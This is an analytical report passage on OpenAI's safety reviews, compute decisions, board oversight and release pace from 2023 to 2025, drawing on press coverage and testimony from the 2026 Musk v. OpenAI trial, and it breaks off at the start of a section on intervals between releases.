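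OpenAI had real safety reasons for the delay. It told The New York Times in July that it was worried about the model recognising people from photographs, and it trained the model to refuse such requests. It also used the Be My Eyes trial to find errors that could endanger a blind user. The delay is one of the clearest cases in 2023 of the company holding back a finished capability and giving a reason before the launch.

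But a shortage of chips was also a reason. Raza Habib, who ran a London startup called Humanloop, met Altman with other developers in May 2023 and published notes of what Altman said. According to Habib, OpenAI could not offer image input widely until it had more chips, and planned it for 2024. Habib later took the notes down at OpenAI's request. OpenAI released the feature at least three months ahead of that schedule, in the month when reporters said it was trying to beat Gemini. It may have received more chips than it expected, or given image input higher priority because of Google. The safety concerns seem to have affected how OpenAI released image input more than when it did so.

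### The pause letter and Altman's reply

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree quickly. Digital Trends reported that Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the politician Andrew Yang signed. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, also signed.

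The letter quoted OpenAI's February post on planning for AGI, in which the company had written that it might at some point be important for the most advanced projects to get independent review before training new systems, and to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power they used. The letter stated that this point had arrived.

On 13 April, Altman told an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video link that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". An earlier draft had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and Altman called the letter "sort of silly" on that subject. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, and he pointed to the six months OpenAI had waited before releasing GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

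In a concession that got less attention, he then said OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. Altman was right that a pause on training would not have covered these issues. It would not have stopped OpenAI from launching plugins, for example. But this also means that the absence of GPT-5 did not prove OpenAI was being careful in general.

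On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. If he was telling the truth, OpenAI did roughly what the letter had asked of it for at least seven months, without agreeing to do so. This was not a pause in the letter's sense, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it, OpenAI was free to change its mind, and Google was training Gemini at the time.

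### Twenty-nine months without GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost 29 months after GPT-4. It had taken longer, almost 34 months, to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the gap before GPT-5 may need less explaining than people assume.

Going by model names also makes the wait for a much better model than GPT-4 look longer than it was. Epoch AI's scores put GPT-4o, from May 2024, only three points above the original GPT-4. OpenAI's first large improvement was o1-preview in September 2024, which scored 135.9 and was the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4.5 followed in February 2025. OpenAI therefore took about 18 months to improve on GPT-4 by a wide margin, and its rivals had caught up with GPT-4 by the twelfth month.

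OpenAI's next big training run seems to have started late. On 28 May 2024, about 21 months after GPT-4's main training ended, the company announced that it had "recently begun" training its next frontier model. It did smaller or experimental runs in between, and it may have used the word "frontier" loosely, but it has published nothing that describes a full-scale run during its lead.

### Caution

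OpenAI did not claim that it was holding off on training GPT-5 for safety reasons. This is fairly strong evidence against caution as the main reason, because in April 2023 Altman was answering critics who wanted OpenAI to wait for safety's sake, and the obvious reply would have been that it had already decided to. He did cite safety to explain the time OpenAI had taken over GPT-4.

When Altman gave reasons, they were technical. At an event in India in June, he said that OpenAI had a lot of work to do before it started GPT-5 and was still developing the new ideas it needed. AIwire (2023) reported from the April event that he doubted whether making models bigger would necessarily bring further advances. Habib's notes from May differ somewhat. In them, Altman said that larger models were still getting better as predicted, but that OpenAI could not keep multiplying their size as it had, and would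 perhaps double or triple it each year.

Epoch's estimates of training computation somewhat support the doubts about size. GPT-4.5 used about 18 times as much as GPT-4 and scored 12 points higher. GPT-5 used perhaps three times as much as GPT-4, a figure Epoch labels speculative, and scored 24 points higher. OpenAI eventually got most of its progress from the new method behind o1. In 2023 it may not have known how to build a model good enough to be called GPT-5.

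OpenAI also appears to have worked on a successor throughout its lead. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the GPT-5 project, code-named Orion, had been under way for more than 18 months, which puts its start around mid-2023. The newspaper described at least two large training runs with disappointing results. In November 2023 Altman confirmed to the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. This is compatible with his earlier denials, since research on a model precedes its training, but OpenAI would probably not have done this work if it had been deliberately waiting.

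### Chips

The evidence for a shortage is much better, and most of it was recorded at the time. OpenAI first limited GPT-4 subscribers to 100 messages every four hours and soon cut this to 25 every three hours. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI was so short of chips that "the less people use our products, the better". In November, a week after its developer conference, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them, and it resumed about a month later. Altman also told the Financial Times in November that there had been a "brutal crunch" all year in the supply of Nvidia's chips.

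The shortage affected the whole industry. Training and running large models depended on Nvidia's H100, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could not keep up with demand for the process that joins each chip to its memory. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in September 2023 that this bottleneck would take about 18 months to clear. OpenAI therefore could not solve the problem with Microsoft's money alone.

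A rough calculation shows what the shortage could have prevented. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Over 100 days, one chip would then perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. Combined with Epoch's estimates, this gives:

| Model | Estimated training computation (operations) | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
| --- | --- | --- |
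| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 6,000 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | about 19,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | about 110,000 |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on older chips, so the first row is only for comparison. No company had 110,000 H100s in one place in 2023, so a model the size of GPT-4.5 was almost certainly out of reach during the lead. OpenAI and Microsoft could probably have assembled the 19,000 chips needed for a model three times the size of GPT-4 by early 2024 if they had made it their priority, though this would have left fewer for ChatGPT.

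### Arrakis

Citing people with knowledge of the matter, the technology news site The Information reported in October 2023 that OpenAI had abandoned the launch of a model code-named Arrakis by the middle of that year because it did not run as efficiently as the company had expected. Engineers had begun work on Arrakis around the time ChatGPT became a sensation. The model would have let OpenAI run the chatbot more cheaply. A successful launch would also have shown Microsoft how quickly OpenAI could produce successive large models, which would have been useful while the two companies were finishing their $10 billion deal.

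The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* described Arrakis as relying partly on sparsity, a technique that reduces computation by using only some of a network's parts for each input. Training started in the spring of 2023, but the team found the performance inadequate and gave up after about a month of adjustments. According to the article, some of the work might go into Gobi, the planned model for text and images. Ben's Bites, a newsletter, added that researchers then turned to making GPT-4 itself faster, which led to GPT-4 Turbo. These accounts all seem to be based on The Information's story and its unnamed sources.

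Arrakis is a poor explanation for the missing GPT-5. It was meant to match GPT-4 at a lower cost, and its failure set back OpenAI's work on a cheaper model by perhaps half a year. Arrakis might have delayed GPT-5 by taking up researchers and chips, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Arrakis is more useful as evidence about OpenAI's intentions. By The Decoder's dates, training began in the same season that Altman told his audience OpenAI was not training GPT-5. The project didn't contradict that statement, and it would not have broken the proposed pause, since the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. But Altman's answer did not mean that OpenAI had stopped building large models. A few months after it finished training GPT-4, while no rival had anything as good, the company was starting another model and hoping to show its main investor how fast it could work.

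### Products

The table of releases suggests that OpenAI put much of its effort into selling what it already had. Its staff roughly doubled during 2023, from about 375 in January to about 770 in November. The focus on selling fits an ordinary commercial calculation. OpenAI was turning away customers for GPT-4, the best model available, so a better model would have done little for it, while each reduction in cost let it serve more people with the same chips.

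But OpenAI's shift to products cannot explain the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The company sold very little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that gap was even longer. Many of the people who build phone apps and business accounts could not have trained GPT-5 anyway.

The stronger form of this explanation is a shortage of chips rather than people, but that shortage was partly OpenAI's choice. Chips that served ChatGPT's users were unavailable for training, yet OpenAI kept ChatGPT free and kept adding features that increased its use, even as it complained about demand. If the next model had been its top priority, it could have put more of its chips into training. OpenAI had less to lose by delaying that model because it was ahead, and it seems to have used much of its lead to expand its business.

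## Safety reviews and board oversight in 2023

OpenAI could have expanded its business in 2023 and still used its lead for safety by finishing its safety reviews before every launch and paying for research that earned no money. It had an internal body for the reviews and made a public promise about the research. Much of what outsiders know about both comes from former staff and directors, several of whom testified in spring 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

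### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed OpenAI's models before release and was separate from the nonprofit's board of directors. In a statement for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the two companies had established the safety board's processes in 2021, "well ahead of regulation". The reviews therefore predate ChatGPT and did not result from OpenAI's lead, though the lead should have made them easier to respect.

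According to Microsoft, it and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before it went into a product. Their teams documented for the reviewers how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including the results of adversarial tests. The reviewers also considered the model's new capabilities. Several frontier models, including GPT-4, went through this process. Microsoft then reviewed each finished product separately, since it could add safeguards, such as filters, that the model itself lacked.

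Microsoft did not say what the review thresholds were. A threshold also lets a company argue that an update to an approved model needs no new review. Because Microsoft and OpenAI shared the board, it worked only if both companies used it.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft gave some Bing users in India a chatbot running on an early version of GPT-4, which the Deployment Safety Board had not yet reviewed. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarising an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

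Microsoft's public statements about its tests in India were first incomplete and then wrong. In February 2023, when Bing's strange behaviour was in the news, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may have been true of 2020, but the statement did not mention GPT-4. Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, later told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft afterwards confirmed that they had. The company had good reason not to admit this, so the basic facts are reliable.

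OpenAI appears to have been the more cautious partner. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too quickly, and that Microsoft launched anyway. Microsoft had a stronger reason to hurry because it was far behind Google in search, while OpenAI had no close rival in language models. But OpenAI had supplied the model, and its advice did not stop the test.

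Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about India as a witness for Musk. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not present a huge risk but was concerned about the precedent, because the company needed "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably" as the technology became more powerful. Her testimony is persuasive partly because she played down the danger, when Musk's side would have preferred that she emphasize it.

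OpenAI's lawyers then got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. This is a fair point against Musk as a champion of safety, but it has no bearing on whether Microsoft and OpenAI followed their own rules.

The nonprofit's directors learned of the test by accident. According to Madhyamam, someone informally told Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur on the board, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Altman's silence was innocent if he didn't yet know, but at least one person with access to the directors knew by the end of that meeting.

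### GPT-4 Turbo

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo arose inside OpenAI about a year later. Press accounts sometimes confuse it with the India test, but Microsoft was not the one accused of avoiding a review, and this time the review took place.

In a video deposition played in court in May 2026, Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the safety board reviewed the model. Press reports identify it as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched on 6 November 2023.

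The explanation may be innocent. GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper version of a model the board had already approved, and it might not have reached a new threshold. Altman could have misremembered or misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer. At the trial, he disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. However, Murati was his deputy on this kind of question, and she had no obvious reason to invent a conversation that Kwon could contradict.

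According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave the jury a more damaging version, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, to assume this was true. Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo's claim that there was no review contradicts the account of Murati, who was at OpenAI at the time.

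By Murati's account, the safeguard worked only because she doubted what her boss had told her and asked someone else. The episode also casts some doubt on the idea that a lead removes the temptation to skip steps. No rival had matched the original GPT-4 by November 2023, and customers could have kept using it while the reviewers finished.

### What the directors could see

McCauley joined the board in 2018. She testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that she had been cautiously optimistic about its structure, which she thought could resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed, and by 2023, she said, "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

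Other accounts give some support to her doubts. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told the directors in late 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but that Toner asked for the paperwork and found the safety board had approved only one. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell whether those processes worked.

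The directors were not especially curious either. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who red-teamed GPT-4 in 2022, took his safety concerns to a director who, he has said, had not tried the model. Labenz later came to think that OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 had been much larger and more successful than he could see at the time, and that releasing the model in March 2023 was probably for the best.

### Decoding Intentions

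In October 2023 Toner criticised OpenAI in print while she was still one of its directors. She wrote *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) with two co-authors for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of it is about how governments can convince one another that they mean what they say about AI. The authors' answer is the costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price in politics, reputation or money if it doesn't follow through. They distinguish four kinds:

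| Kind of signal | How the cost works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | The sender commits itself in front of an audience that will notice if it backs out | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | The sender accepts the cost from the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | The sender will pay in the future | Long-term checks on how data centres use AI chips |
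| Reducible costs | The sender pays up front but can offset the cost over time | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

In a case study on companies that release language models, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers had received the GPT-4 system card well, but that it had done less to convince others of OpenAI's commitment to safety because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI had presumably seen no need to test ChatGPT's safety in as much detail, because customers were already using its underlying model. But ChatGPT's success made competitors rush, and Google created its Green Lane to get products through review faster. OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid this kind of race.

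"Decoding Intentions" contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back until another company released something comparable. The paper classed the delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic kept losing potential business for as long as it waited.

"Decoding Intentions" was right about ChatGPT's effect on Google's safety reviews. Whether ChatGPT was a signal is more debatable, since OpenAI meant it as a demo and expected few users, though the paper allows that companies can send signals without intending to. The paper's praise for Anthropic has a bigger problem, because a costly signal has to reach its audience. The rumour that reached OpenAI in November 2022 apparently left out Anthropic's decision to wait, so the costly delay signalled nothing to the company that most needed to know about it.

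The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had reproached Toner for the paper and told colleagues in an email that it was harmful to OpenAI, particularly while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner, who had written the paper for policymakers as a Georgetown researcher, defended it as academic work. She later said on the podcast that Altman had responded by lying to other directors to try to remove her from the board.

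Altman's complaint would be reasonable at an ordinary company, where directors do not usually publish unfavourable comparisons with a competitor. But OpenAI's directors were there to uphold the Charter, including its warning about competitive races. If they couldn't rely on what management told them in private, public criticism was one of the few tools they had left, though the strongest was to replace the chief executive.

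### Altman's dismissal and release pace

On 17 November 2023, eleven days after the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman returned within five days, after Microsoft intervened and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

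*Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, The New Yorker's investigation (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), describes secret memos that Sutskever sent to three fellow directors in autumn 2023, after weeks of private discussion about whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company. His doubts had grown as he became convinced that OpenAI was nearing AGI, its long-term goal. His role gives some support to the common view of the dispute as a fight between cautious directors and a chief executive in a hurry, but he was worried about who would be in charge of a very powerful system, which is different from wanting GPT-4 Turbo released later.

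Nearly everyone involved has denied that concerns about safety or speed caused Altman's dismissal. The day after it, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that it was not a response to the company's safety practices. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner wrote on leaving the board that the directors were "not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI had hired to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

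Some of the people who made these denials had reasons to. Lightcap needed to calm customers, WilmerHale was reporting to the directors who had replaced Toner and McCauley, and many people had accused Toner and her fellow directors of nearly destroying a company over abstract fears. But Toner has otherwise been one of OpenAI's sharpest critics on safety, and she repeated her denial under oath, testifying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

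Safety was an indirect factor in Altman's dismissal. The directors believed he had misled people about safety reviews, among other things, but they probably did not dismiss him to slow OpenAI down. To delay a release, a board would first have to know it was coming and what the reviewers thought of it.

The outcome of Altman's dismissal bears more on release pace than the motive for it does. It showed that the directors' ultimate power was hard to use at a company as successful as OpenAI had become. The dismissal endangered a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left. Khaleej Times reported that Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she wanted Altman to remain, although she had also accused him of creating chaos. Sutskever testified that he had signed the letter supporting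 Altman's return because he wanted to save the company from destruction.

Even employees who cared most about safety had reason to back Altman. Campbell signed a letter calling for his return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

In November 2023 OpenAI's commercial lead weakened its directors' position, because it made disrupting the company more damaging and gave employees and Microsoft a strong interest in stopping the directors. The visible effect on releases was small: OpenAI postponed its store for custom chatbots from late November to January. Toner and McCauley resigned, and Campbell testified that the directors who replaced them lacked the same kind of safety experience.

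### The promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it did not know how to solve this problem. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly in the form of chips, which OpenAI complained all year of lacking.

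OpenAI's promise was an example of what *Decoding Intentions* calls "tying hands", because it was public and included a specific number. Keeping it would have required chips that could have served customers, so it was a better test of OpenAI's priorities than most of what the company said about safety in 2023.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to that share. Its allocation came out of the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, then the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. By this account, Murati, who had insisted on a review of GPT-4 Turbo, was among those who made the decisions, which makes it hard to divide OpenAI's leadership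 into a careful side and a reckless one.

The promise was vague, which gives OpenAI some defence. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. The source gave the 1% and 2% figures as examples, and nobody has published a measurement of what the team received.

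The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none that it bought later. If OpenAI's total computing power had grown fivefold over the four years, the full promised share would have been 4% of it by the end.

Research groups generally want more chips, and Kahn's sources were mostly sympathetic to the team. They spoke anonymously, saying they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. When Leike resigned, he gave a similar account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman thanked him publicly and said OpenAI would keep improving its safety work, with more emphasis on testing the models it was building.

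The team produced research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage prevented the team's more ambitious projects.

Kahn's sources gave different accounts of the safety team's chip shortage. Five said it got worse after the failed dismissal, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for more chips. One said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If that person was right, OpenAI was already neglecting its promise to the team in the summer and autumn of 2023, when Claude 2 was its nearest rival and Sutskever was still on the board. In both accounts, OpenAI was overstretched but had a clear lead, and it gave its safety researchers far fewer chips than it had promised.

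### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI did not write down general rules for releasing dangerous models until the end of 2023. It announced a Preparedness team in October and published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, on 18 December.

The framework covered four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting on their own. OpenAI would rate each model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if none of those ratings was critical. It also promised to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power used to train a model doubled.

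These rules improved on the process for GPT-4 because outsiders could see in advance which results would stop a release, whereas nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knew the Deployment Safety Board's thresholds. Their weakness was that OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the tests and could revise both.

OpenAI's lead does not seem to explain the framework's origin very well. Britain asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit, and Microsoft's reply in autumn 2023 mentioned that OpenAI was working on a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". Anthropic had published its own version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. OpenAI was thus writing its rules when a government was asking for them and a smaller rival already had some. Its researchers may well have wanted such rules for their own reasons, but the company published them twelve days after Google announced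 Gemini, too late to govern any of its many releases that year.

The framework gave OpenAI's leadership the final say on releases, after advice from an internal safety group, and allowed the board of directors to reverse a decision. A month earlier, the directors had used a stronger power by firing Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was reinstated within days. The board also had to learn of a decision in time to reverse it, and McCauley complained that directors were not told in time.

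### The trial as a source

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Microsoft was also a defendant. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Safety reviews came up because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that the nonprofit had neglected its mission.

Testimony under oath is better evidence than an anonymous quotation because witnesses can be cross-examined and risk prosecution if they lie. But almost everyone with something to say about safety at OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, all of which would have hurt a competitor of his company xAI. Murati now runs her own AI company. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats after voting against Altman,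 and Altman was defending his job.

For that reason, the most useful testimony is what witnesses conceded against their own side. Campbell, for example, said the model in India was not very risky. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI.

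OpenAI's defence was mostly about money and motives. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). In a court filing a year before the trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk could not tolerate the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and had set out to "take down OpenAI" while building a competitor. The company also argued that Musk had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Sarah Eddy, one of its lawyers, told the jury that there was no evidence of restrictions on Musk's donations (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

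Even if these arguments are all correct, they don't address Murati's claim that Altman told her a lawyer had waived a review. The need for capital explains why OpenAI sold products, but not why Altman would have said that. OpenAI's best general defense on safety is that it publishes its safety framework and evaluations of its models. Campbell's comparison with xAI also supports the view that OpenAI was not unusually careless.

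On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the case. According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that the cut-off dates for his claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and the jurors found that any harm to him had come earlier. GPT-4 Turbo, the Superalignment promise and Altman's dismissal all came after those dates, so the verdict did not settle whether the testimony about OpenAI's conduct during its lead was true.

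Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. International Business Times reported in the summer that xAI had an appeal before the same court, but in a separate case accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. An appeal in the charity case would probably depend on when Musk should have known about OpenAI's change of structure, which has little to do with how the company reviewed its models.

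## 2024 to 2026: what changed when rivals caught up

OpenAI's capability lead ended in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. If the lead had been slowing OpenAI down, the company should have sped up afterwards. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was releasing models much closer together and giving some testers only days with a new model. It had also adopted a rule that let it weaken its safeguards in response to a rival. But chip supply and how OpenAI improved its models had also changed, so the timing alone does not prove that competition was the cause.

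### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, ten weeks after Claude 3 Opus came out and the day before Google's I/O developer conference. Fortune (2024) wrote that GPT-4 was still the industry's "gold standard" but that Anthropic, Google and others were claiming to match it on some benchmarks. Mann reports in *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI* that Google posted a demonstration of its own voice assistant about 30 minutes before OpenAI's live stream.

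By OpenAI's account, GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, was better with speech and images, and cost developers half as much. It was not a large step up in ability, but it was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 rules for testing dangerous capabilities before a release.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to three people familiar with the matter. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

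A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the team had done the evaluations in a single week. He said a week was enough but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. His team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that there would be little time for the review. He said the team's conclusion afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

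The fallback plan was a real safeguard because it gave OpenAI an easy way to act on a bad test result. It also shows how firmly the company had committed to releasing GPT-4o in May. The tests could change which version came out, but they were unlikely to delay the release. Employees expected the model to pass, so the danger was probably small, and they mostly objected to the precedent.

OpenAI hurried its safety reviews both before and after March 2024, so the end of its lead doesn't fully explain the haste. According to Murati's testimony, Altman wrongly told her in November 2023, when OpenAI was still ahead, that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review.

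OpenAI was more patient with GPT-4o's voice. At launch it released only text and image features, and said in its post *Hello GPT-4o* that the rest needed weeks or months of further work, partly on safety. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and worked from early March until late June. OpenAI found that the model occasionally imitated the user's own voice, and it built a filter to cut off such conversations. As with image input in 2023, OpenAI advertised a feature and then held it back for a reason it gave in advance, so it kept this habit after losing its lead.

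OpenAI became slower to publish its safety tests. It had released GPT-4's system card on launch day, but GPT-4o's came out on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. Until then the public had little beyond the company's assurance that the model posed no more than a medium risk.

### DeepSeek and o3

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released R1, a reasoning model that people quickly compared with the best American ones. DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app in Apple's store. On 27 January Altman called R1 impressive, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and added, "we will pull up some releases" (The Hill, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*). The Standard took this as a promise to launch some products sooner (*Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*).

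Leaders of AI companies rarely say openly that a competitor has changed their release dates. But Altman's post came on a day when DeepSeek had sent technology shares tumbling, and he had good reason to reassure investors. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later. Altman had already said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that the model was about two weeks away, so DeepSeek can't have moved that release by much.

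More serious evidence appeared in April 2025. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had just days for o3, the company's next large reasoning model. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

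Extra testing time can matter because some problems take a while to find. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were not found until two months into testing. METR, which grew out of the ARC team that had tested GPT-4, also evaluated o3. It wrote that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that it expected the model could do better with more effort by testers (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*).

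Some of the complaints also applied to testing from when OpenAI had no close rival. The Financial Times' sources objected that OpenAI had tested checkpoints instead of the final models, and had fine-tuned only older models to find out how dangerous they could become. ARC had also worked with early versions of GPT-4 and had not been able to fine-tune them. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said automated tests had helped it find a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

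### Gaps and intervals

The contrast between six months and a few days is also somewhat unfair, since the six months included ordinary product work on GPT-4 and the days covered only particular tests of o3. OpenAI had shown an early version of o3 on 20 December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for access, almost four months before the release. The table separates the official dates from what the press reported:

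| Model | Official dates | Press reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Main training ended August 2022, release 14 March 2023 (about seven months) | Six months of testing |
| GPT-4o | Outside testing began early March 2024, release 13 May 2024 (about ten weeks) | One week for the main risk tests, which OpenAI's team confirmed |
| o3 | First shown 20 December 2024, release 16 April 2025 (almost four months) | Days for some testers |
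| GPT-5.2 | With selected customers for "several weeks", release 11 December 2025 | OpenAI brought the release forward within December |

Only the official figure for GPT-4 measures the time from training to release. For the later models, the official column starts with the earliest known use outside the development team, so the actual gaps were probably longer. Even so, outside experts had access to GPT-4 for about three times as long before its release as they had to GPT-4o.

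The time between models is easier to compare, because all the release dates are official:

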